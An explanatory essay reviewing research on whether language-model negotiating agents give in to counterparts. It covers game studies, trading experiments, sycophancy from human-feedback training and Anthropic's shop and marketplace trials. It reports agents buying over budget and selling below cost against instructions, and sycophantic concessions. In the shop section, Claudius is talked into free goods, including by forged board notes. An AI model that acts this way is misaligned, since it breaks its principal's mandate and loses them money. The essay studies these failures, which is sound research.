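In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer up to five attempts to split $10, so the responder could reject an offer and wait for another. The sum doesn't shrink, and both players get nothing only if the responder rejects all five offers. Rejecting a poor offer in the first four rounds therefore costs nothing, and a responder who accepts $1 straight away gives up four chances of a better offer. The researchers nevertheless count accepting the first offer as the rational choice, which makes sense only in the one-shot game, so a responder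 who always gives in immediately is perfectly rational by their definition.

Each player was told to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. How the players reasoned before acting also varied. Some didn't reason explicitly, some thought step by step, and others used theory of mind, which means reasoning about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Six models played ten games in each condition, for a total of 2,700 games.

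Two fair players always reached a deal. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder did so in 95% of games, and two greedy players in 93.7%. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, but on average they settled for 60 to 64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, and they suspect the proposers took less because the models had been trained to be cooperative. In October 2026 they withdrew an earlier finding that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from their assigned role, because it resulted from an error in the analysis.

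The results for theory of mind are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, it brought play closer to human norms, but most of the effects of reasoning method were no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for the similarity between games in the same condition. Most of the effects of the assigned personalities remained significant.

A smaller check on newer models shows how little the acceptance rate reveals. These are the results when Claude Opus 4.8 played both sides, with a greedy proposer and no added reasoning, over ten games worth $100 in total:

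| Responder's instructions | Acceptance rate | Average rounds | Proposer's total | Responder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 100% | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Greedy | 100% | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Selfless | 100% | 1 | $90 | $10 |

The selfless responder took $1 per game at the first opportunity, while the other two held out until the last round and got $5. It was following its instructions, so this isn't capitulation if those instructions represent what its principal wants. With the other two, the proposer opened by claiming at least 70% and ended up with an even split, even though it had the stronger position because a responder who turned down the fifth offer would get nothing.

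In three of GPT-5.4 nano's ten games between a selfless proposer and a greedy responder, the responder accepted a split that gave it nothing. Both players acted against their assigned personalities, so the most likely explanation is that one of them confused the two shares.

### Cooperating after a betrayal

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, players can reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating can earn more over time.

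Giving in here means continuing to cooperate with someone who keeps defecting. Compare a player that always cooperates with one that reciprocates by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, they score as follows:

| Player | Own score against a cooperator | Own score against a defector | Defector's score | Cooperation rate across both games |
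|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Reciprocates | 30 | 9 | 14 | 55% |

A player that reciprocates and one that always yields are indistinguishable when their opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the reciprocator loses out once and then protects itself, while the yielding player gets nothing in any round but still has the higher cooperation rate.

Two measures separate the yielding player from the reciprocator. The first is conditional cooperation, which is how often a player cooperates after the opponent has cooperated and how often after the opponent has defected. The second is the loss against an exploiter, measured as the shortfall from the best possible score. Against a constant defector that score is 10, so the yielding player loses 10 points and the reciprocator loses 1. A cleverer exploiter could do better against the reciprocator by cooperating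 for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which would give the exploiter 32 points and the reciprocator 27.

Some forgiveness is useful, however. If two players each copy the other's last move and one defects by accident, they will take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Either can end this by cooperating after the other defects, so doing that occasionally isn't surrender.

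*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises two studies that used these games on older models. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first. Akata and colleagues found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 2 did well in games that reward self-interest but less well in games where both sides' gains depend on trust.

Affonso's results from April 2026 show how quickly such findings go out of date. Cooperation rates fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The highest rate was 71.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot games.

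Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves but after only 4.5% of their defections, which suggests that it is not the easiest model to exploit, even if it might look that way. One of Affonso's figures illustrates its style with a response in which it cooperates after a betrayal, but by these numbers that response is rare.

We can use the conditional rates and the payoffs above to estimate what an opponent would earn from each model per round after the first. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3 points whenever the model cooperates. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the model cooperates and 1 when it doesn't.

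| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent's points from cooperating | Opponent's points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| A player that always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 5.00 |

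Llama 3.3 70B is the most profitable of the four models to betray, although it cooperates less than a quarter of the time. It is still far from fully exploitable, since it would earn about 0.78 points per round against a constant defector, compared with 1 for a player that always defects.

These are rough estimates, because Affonso pooled the conditional rates across ten different games and all opponents. The overall cooperation rates are even harder to compare, because the cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per condition. A model with Claude Opus 4.6's conditional rates would cooperate only about 49% of the time if its opponents cooperated in half the rounds.

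The last round is a better test of whether a player will give something for nothing, because nobody can reward or punish the choice afterward. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with about 10 to 20% for people in final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most earlier rounds but never in the last. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates in the last round gives up 1 or 2 points. That is small next to the 30 it can earn from ten rounds of mutual cooperation, but a principal who only wants money would still prefer Gemini's choice.

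Recent models also do not cooperate by default in every game. In *CoopEval* (2026), GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, even when it would play with the same players again.

A player may also cooperate because it has misjudged its opponent. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed the reasoning of a small model in 250 games against five fixed strategies. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting was the best response all along, but the model sometimes failed to recognise its opponent's strategy in early rounds.

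The model also made the opposite mistake, which made it too stubborn. Against a tit-for-tat player, it often decided after a run of mutual defections that the opponent would always defect, so it kept defecting even though cooperating could have restored mutual cooperation. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

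Scoring rules can also make a model look firmer than it is. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry. A model that formats its answers badly would therefore seem harder to exploit.

### Similar totals from different trades

Trading games are closer to ordinary negotiation because the players choose what to offer. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1. Players took turns proposing a total of nine trades, and the other two accepted or declined each one. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to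 make the trade.

The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They repeated the games with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for the task. A Bayesian agent estimates how likely the other players are to hold various private values, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and updates its estimates when players accept or decline. It accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

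The table shows the results in three colours. The possible surplus is the most a group could gain in total without making any player worse off.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain, accepted trades | Proposer's average gain if rejected trades had gone through | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
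| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o earned about the same total surplus, but they traded differently. People tended to exchange equal numbers of chips and asked for more value. GPT-4o offered many chips for few and kept little of the gain, and the others usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for much more, and the others often refused, but the trades that went through earned them the highest surplus.

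This difference doesn't show up in the totals, because they add up all three players' gains. Asking for more green chips, like raising the price of the machine, only moves value from one player to another. When everyone in a group makes generous offers, each player can also get back from the others what it gives away.

That would not work against a player who only takes. But each group in the experiment contained only one kind of player, so we don't know how much GPT-4o would have lost to people or to Bayesian agents. A mixed group would test exploitability better.

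Agreeing too quickly to generous trades can also cost a player money later, even when every deal is profitable. Qian and colleagues describe a player who accepts a trade worth $1.80 and then doesn't have enough chips for the next one, which would have been worth $2. They found that GPT-4o often lost better opportunities by committing its chips early.

In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about $0.30 on average when its proposals were accepted, although it was instructed not to propose losing trades. This might reflect poor arithmetic rather than a tendency to please. People could see how a proposed trade would change the value of their chips, whereas the models had to calculate this when making proposals.

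Qian and colleagues published the study in March 2026, but the versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro they tested date from May 2024. The results are therefore better evidence that totals can hide concessions than that current models make them.

### A principal, several issues and a conversation

In most of these games, the player has no principal and receives the points itself, at least on paper, so nobody else has told it what to protect or consented to a sacrifice. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by asking people how appropriate it is to reject each possible ultimatum offer, and whether they expect something different from a model acting for them. If a principal would rather get nothing than accept an insulting $1, an agent that accepts it has given in, even though it has maximised the money.

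The ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma also have no second issue on which a player could be compensated for a concession. The chip game does allow such exchanges, but its players can't explain their needs or ask for reasons. *Skill Issue* (2026) adds free-form messages to the prisoner's dilemma, so players can make promises and deceive each other before they choose. However, the winner is the player with the higher total. A tit-for-tat player can therefore only tie or lose, because it never defects more often than its opponent, and this is true even when it earns far more than a constant defector would.

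There is some direct evidence that behaviour in one game doesn't predict behaviour in another. The models Affonso tested also played bargaining games, and those that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. Even a reliable measure of how often a model cooperates may therefore be little help in predicting the price it would accept for its principal.

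## Do language models concede in order to please?

An agent that pays 95 for a machine it could have bought for 80 may have yielded because the seller complained, or it may have miscalculated. These faults need different remedies. Here, a model concedes to please if, for the same deal, it gives up more when a refusal would upset or disappoint the counterpart than when it would not. This definition leaves open whether a language model can want to please anyone.

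### How approval could train a model to yield

A newly built language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree.

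Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can make a model much more sycophantic. In the standard formula, the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are e^(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the answers' scores. If two answers differ only in how agreeable they are, and raters choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and its score is 0.41 higher. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the agreeable one 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, and developers can correct for such biases.

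*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several families of models and traced it partly to raters' preference for agreeable answers. The paper suggests that training on this preference also gives an agent an incentive to concede too early, and offers this as a possible explanation alongside poor reasoning.

Experiments provide good evidence that friendliness can cause sycophancy in ordinary chats. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users added a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France,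 the gap was 11 points. Training on cold, concise versions of the same answers didn't have this effect. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test, so lost ability doesn't explain most of the errors.

The layout of a chat gives one reason to expect a model's habit of pleasing users to carry over to a counterpart. A chat model receives standing instructions in a system prompt and then messages from a user, whom it has learned to satisfy. In a negotiation, the principal's instructions can go into the system prompt while the counterpart's offers arrive as the user's messages, which puts the counterpart in the user's place. Eom and Khandwekar (2026) set up their buyers and sellers this way in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*.

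This argument isn't conclusive, because training also teaches models to follow the system prompt, and a model eager to please its principal would haggle hard. The warmth experiments also didn't test how a warm model treats an opponent, since the person with the mistaken belief was the one the model was supposed to help.

### Other reasons for a bad deal

At least four other explanations could account for the same 95. For example, the agent may be bad at arithmetic or planning, as in the supply-chain experiment. Liang and Xu concluded from that experiment that a model's capability determines how much surplus it realises and how reliably it avoids money-losing contracts.

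A model's concession may also be due to anchoring, in which the first number offered pulls the final one towards it. In the car sale that Cosentino and colleagues studied, opening offers influenced the final deals more than how much each side valued the terms did.

The mandate may explain the concession. If the company said only "buy the machine, we have 100", an agent that agrees to pay 95 is arguably following its instructions. The agent may also tend to finish its task, and a signed contract looks more like a finished task than a walkout does.

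These explanations make different predictions about what would change the price:

| Explanation | Should change the price | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the counterpart | The counterpart's tone, or who the counterpart is | A tool that calculates the agent's gain |
| Poor arithmetic or planning | A tool that calculates the agent's gain | The counterpart's tone |
| Anchoring | The counterpart's first number | The counterpart's tone |
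| Weak or ambiguous mandate | A precise limit and goal | Who the counterpart is |
| Finishing the task | Telling the agent that a justified refusal counts as success | Who the counterpart is |

Several of them may be true of the same agent.

### Shopping with someone else's money

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *PieArena*) recorded many kinds of bad deal in one experiment. Nine models haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model bought from and sold to every model, itself included. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had to get the lowest price it could within a budget, and the seller the highest price it could without going below cost.

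Each pair negotiated over each product with five different budgets: 20% above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, and 20% below wholesale. With the lowest budget there is no bargaining zone, so every deal is a false agreement. These are the percentages of all negotiations in which each model broke its limit:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
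| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer went over budget when it could afford the retail price. Most sellers sold below cost more often when the buyer had the lowest budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those negotiations, and o4-mini did so occasionally, though never with any other budget.

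Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the broken budgets, because the prompt repeatedly told the buyer to stay within its budget and to reject any offer it couldn't afford. Selling below cost to a buyer who pleads poverty does look like an attempt to please. But Qwen2.5-7B, which broke its limits most often, was also especially prone to holding out too long. When it had a low budget, it often kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation hit the 30-round limit. A model acting mainly to please would have agreed, and one acting mainly to finish would have agreed or left, whereas poor judgement explains both faults.

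Other results point to capability. Zhu and colleagues combined their measures of bargaining success into one score and found a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.87 with MATH, a test of mathematics. Better bargainers also tended to have fewer faults, with a correlation of −0.67 across six models. These correlations don't rule out sycophancy, because more capable models have usually also been trained differently. Capability doesn't explain everything either, since o3 was the best bargainer overall but went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

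Some of the smaller differences may not be real. GPT-4o read the conversations to decide whether the buyer had accepted and at what price, so if it misread a message, a sensible refusal could be recorded as a purchase over budget.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one example from the study. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but its agent agreed to pay $900, a clear breach of the buyer's limit. The agent may have been trying to please the seller, but it may instead have compared the price with the original $1,000 and seen $900 as a discount.

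### Buyers with too much money

Large budgets led some buyers to pay more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models all did this at least occasionally. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer told it, the seller asked for about that much, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

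Revealing the budget when asked is the kind of obliging behaviour that training for helpfulness would produce, but the price that follows looks more like anchoring on the budget. It's unclear how firmly the buyers were told to keep the budget private. The paper's shortened version of the buyer's prompt includes an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, but the full version in the appendix does not. A separate prompt for the opening message instructs the buyer to sound friendly and polite.

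Buyers with more money also settled sooner. As the budget rose, the average discount fell, and the gap between the largest and smallest discounts was almost 9 percentage points. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with a budget of 90 needs a discount of at least 10% on a product that retails for 100. But the researchers also saw buyers with generous budgets accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible.

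This is a form of capitulation, but it is weak evidence of a motive to please. The seller would like a high price whatever the buyer's budget is, so a buyer that wanted to please the seller would have the same reason to yield in every case. The cases differed in the budget stated in the buyer's instructions. The simplest explanation is that the model treated this budget as a target and stopped bargaining once the price was within it. A principal could test this by giving the agent a budget below the most the principal would pay, but would also lose some worthwhile deals.

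### Taking the first proposal

In a market with many sellers, an agent can fail its principal without haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Assistant agents represent customers who want, for instance, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking. They search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. Because the customers' preferences and the businesses' menus and prices are synthetic, the researchers can calculate how good each purchase was for the customer.

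The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search results were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

An agent that takes the first proposal has failed to compare offers, which may lose its customer a lot but isn't necessarily a concession. Sycophancy might play a part, since accepting pleases the business that is asking. But accepting also disappoints every business that answers later, so the agent pleases one business whichever it picks. A tendency to finish the task fits better, because the customer asked for an order and the first proposal lets the agent place one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the first business write curtly and the second warmly, then swap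 the tones. If the agent still takes whichever proposal comes first, tone isn't the reason.

### Does a friendly agent give more away?

If agreeableness were the problem, friendly negotiators should get worse results. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organised the largest test of this, an international competition at MIT described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 AI agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests).

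Across all negotiations, warm agents did better. Among those that ended in a deal, they did slightly worse. The regressions for the two contracts, which cover several issues each, give a sense of the size of these effects. For an agent with a dominance score of 0, they predict:

| | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 57% | 73% |
| Points when there is a deal | 1,804 | 1,744 |
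| Points over all negotiations | 1,199 | 1,458 |

The warmest agents earned about 3% fewer points per deal but about 22% more overall, because they had fewer impasses. A principal would gladly accept that tradeoff. The 3% drop may not even come from yielding, since the extra deals they closed may have been difficult ones that lowered the average, as in the freight simulation.

Going from no dominance to full dominance added about 41 points per deal. For the chair, the main text reports that dominant agents claimed more of the value, but the effect is not statistically significant in the regression tables. The paper also says that dominance makes impasses more likely, but its regressions show no clear effect on the deal rate.

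Among individual prompts, a friendly tone is only loosely connected to yielding. An agent using "Mr. Nice Guy", a prompt with a warmth score of 95, constantly thanks the other side and then suggests a price of $0 for a table. "Therapist 2.0" is equally warm but also scores 85 for dominance. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), its agent was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible, and it did well at both. The agent using "The Art of the Deal", told to win by ruthless means, often drove the other agents away and so had trouble claiming value.

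None of this shows that warm agents were trying to please. The people who wrote their prompts told them to be warm and also chose what else to include, so warmth scores may partly reflect better prompts. One of the agents with a warmth score of zero was called "Loser", and its whole prompt told it to be the worst negotiator possible.

The agents on the other side may provide better evidence. They were more willing to make deals with friendly counterparts, as we'd expect if they were inclined to please those who were nice to them. But friendly agents may also have made better offers or asked more useful questions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents did ask more questions, and that asking questions was associated with more deals and more joint value. Since tone and offers varied together, we can't tell from the competition which of them the counterparts responded to.

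### Agreeable on instruction

Eom and Khandwekar did control what they told each agent. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 second-hand items, and each side had a private target price. Some buyers received an extra instruction to make a deal quickly and concede readily, and others an instruction to hold firmly to their target and concede slowly. A neutral group received neither. These are the results in English when the seller was in no hurry:

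| Buyer | Deals | Average price (0 = buyer's target, 1 = seller's target) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 36 of 36 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 4 of 36 | 0.27 |
| Headstrong | 5 of 36 | 0.71 |

The cooperative buyers always made a deal and conceded nearly everything to the sellers. They had been told to concede readily, so this shows obedience to the principal rather than a wish to please the seller. The neutral buyers are more informative about the model's own habits, and they were not at all compliant. The other 32 negotiations ended in a walkout. The buyer left in 28 of those, typically within eight turns and after treating its target as a hard limit.

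Whether leaving was a mistake depends on what "target" meant. If the targets were true limits, there was no bargaining zone, so the neutral buyers were right to leave and all 36 of the cooperative buyers' deals were false agreements. If the targets were only hopes, the neutral buyers gave up deals that both sides might have liked. The prompts didn't specify which, so the mandate was ambiguous.

Including "You need the cash quickly" in the seller's mandate raised the agreement rate from 50% to 80% across all conditions. In English-language negotiations with a cooperative buyer, it also lowered the average price from 0.94 to 0.75.

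Language also had a large effect. Neutral buyers reached agreement in 25% of negotiations in English and 74% in Korean. The buyers' opening offers were almost the same, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded more, by about a third of the distance between the two targets. They also softened their refusals and counter-offers more often, 11.7% of the time compared with 3.6%. Politeness and concessions rose together, as they would if the sellers were trying to please. But Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, and both agents switched languages, so the difference may instead come from how the instructions read in translation.

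When Qwen3.7 Flash played the cooperative buyer in English, it made a deal in only 49% of negotiations, whereas Gemini had agreed almost every time under the same instruction. Prompting a model to have an agreeable personality evidently does not guarantee that it will make a deal.

Some models also show patterns that a wish to please can't easily explain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the midpoint of the bargaining zone was $230,000 and the seller's limit was $225,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000 whichever side they were on. That is the best possible price for a buyer, and a seller who accepts it has surrendered. A model that wanted to please its counterpart would have paid a high price when buying and accepted a low one when selling. The study calls GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour as a buyer "over-compliance" because it hardly ever held its position, but also found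 that GPT-4o-mini was more rigid than people when selling.

That study, *LLM Rationalis?*, found that better models did not negotiate better, but it compared only four models. Results for newer models are more encouraging. The flagship models in the supply-chain experiment signed no money-losing contracts, and in *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students with a semester of negotiation training. If the newest models do have a strong tendency to please, it doesn't stop them from bargaining well in these settings. However, neither experiment put the models under much emotional pressure, which is when such a tendency would be most likely to show.

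### Changing the tone and nothing else

None of these bargaining studies varies the counterpart's tone while keeping its offers the same, which would be the most direct test. Suppose the seller of the machine follows a script, asking for 98, then 95, then 90, and then 85. One version is neutral, another is friendly, and in a third the seller sounds hurt by every refusal. If the agent accepts 85 from the neutral seller but 95 from the hurt one, its principal pays 10 more because of the seller's tone. The agent's arithmetic and the seller's opening price can't explain the difference, because both are the same in every version.

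Ibrahim and colleagues have already used this method on factual questions, keeping each question the same and adding a sentence about the user's feelings or situation. Expressions of sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points, while deference to the model narrowed it to 5.2. A bargaining test could use the same sentences.

Tone can contain information, which makes it hard to tell whether a buyer is conceding in order to please. An angry seller may be about to leave, in which case conceding is sensible. A better test uses a tone for which good bargaining and pleasing require opposite responses. For example, a seller who is sad about having to sell by Friday has revealed a weak position, so a buyer looking after its principal should hold out for longer. A buyer that pays more after hearing this is either trying to be kind or badly confused,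 and asking it which side is under more pressure would help to tell which.

In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), the counterpart's offers follow fixed rules, like those of the suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench*. It opens at a set price, gives up a fixed fraction of the remaining gap after each rejection, and accepts anything within its limit. Researchers could therefore rewrite its messages to vary the tone without changing its offer rules. However, if the agent reveals its reservation value, the counterpart offers exactly that and refuses to move. A friendly tone that led the agent to reveal this value would change the later offers too, so the analysis should separate what the agent disclosed from what it conceded. Switching the counterpart's stance in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) would not isolate tone, because the stance also affects how fast the counterpart concedes and whether it rewards or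 exploits the agent's concessions.

### Changing the counterpart's identity or the mandate

Another test keeps the seller's messages the same but changes who the model is told wrote them. The system prompt might describe the seller as a person, a company's pricing program or a recorded script. A model that learned to yield from human approval should yield less to a recording, which can't be pleased or offended. If it doesn't, its concessions may depend on the chat format rather than on its beliefs about the seller. To check this, researchers could have the principal relay the seller's messages ("The seller now wants 95. What should I reply?"), so that the principal takes the user's place. If concessions then fell sharply, that would suggest the model had been treating the seller as the user, and relaying messages this way would be a simple remedy.

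The mandate should also be varied separately. One agent might be told only to buy the machine. A second might also be given a limit of 100 and told to pay as little as possible. A third might get the same instructions as the second, plus a statement that walking away counts as doing the job well. If a hurt tone from the seller raises the price only under the vague request, the principal can solve the problem by giving clearer instructions. An effect that persists under the clearest mandate would be much stronger evidence of sycophancy.

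The most ambitious approach is to train warm and cold versions of the same model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, check that both calculate their gains correctly, and have them bargain with the same scripted seller. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly trained two versions of each of four small open models, one to favour logic and consistency ("Thinking") and the other to favour personal values and consideration for others ("Feeling"), two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality test. Scores on tests of basic ability hardly changed, with 22 of 24 differences from the original models smaller than 1.2 percentage points.

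The Feeling versions, which were trained to care more about other people's feelings, were more likely than the Thinking versions to walk away when a buyer's offer was low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if consideration for others made a model yield. In two of the models, the difference shrank as the offers improved. The Feeling versions were also less likely to accept proposals in conversations about travel. With the smaller Llama model, they accepted 19%, compared with 39% for the Thinking version. In a separate test of conversations about films, they asked for more information in 75% of their replies, compared with 6% for the Thinking versions. These are small models, and the offers involved no emotional pressure, so the result doesn't show how a warm model would treat a seller who sounded hurt.

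## Do the people represented notice when their agent gives in?

In early 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging platform Slack. Customers tried hard to get discounts. Unlike in most bargaining studies, the goods and the principal were real, and the shop lost real money.

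If real principals can tell when their agent has given in, evaluators can easily check for capitulation by asking them whether they are satisfied. Three of Anthropic's trials give some idea of when this would work.

### The shop

Customers talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some things away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when nearly all of its customers worked there. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was again offering them to people who wanted a discount.

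Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. But some of the shop's losses had other causes. The largest came from metal cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research. Eagerness to please also doesn't explain why it passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

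Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Someone who counted only discounts would have overestimated the improvement.

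Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, which may be why it was so lenient. Anthropic gives more credit to a rule that Claudius had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so part of the drop in discounts may be due to fewer requests.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part. They twice got Claudius to cut all its prices to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its manager's authority. Claudius also ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

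The appeal to communism contained no information about what the goods were worth or what the shop's owner wanted, so Claudius capitulated when it cut prices in response. Its mistake with the forged notes was gullibility, because a real board decision could have changed its mandate.

The journalists had little reason to complain about free goods, so Claudius might have looked like an excellent employee if the shop had judged it by customer ratings. In sales and customer service, the person rating the agent is often the counterpart. The shop's owner could tell that something was wrong from the accounts, which recorded what the shop paid and earned, but someone who sends an agent to buy a single bicycle has no such accounts.

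### A market with an agent on each side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial closer to that situation. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then spent a week posting listings and haggling on Slack without consulting anyone. Each participant had a budget of $100. Afterward, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

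Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't know which until after answering a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people met to exchange the goods.

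The random assignment made it possible to measure what a weaker agent cost its principal:

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Preferred result, among people who had each model once | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

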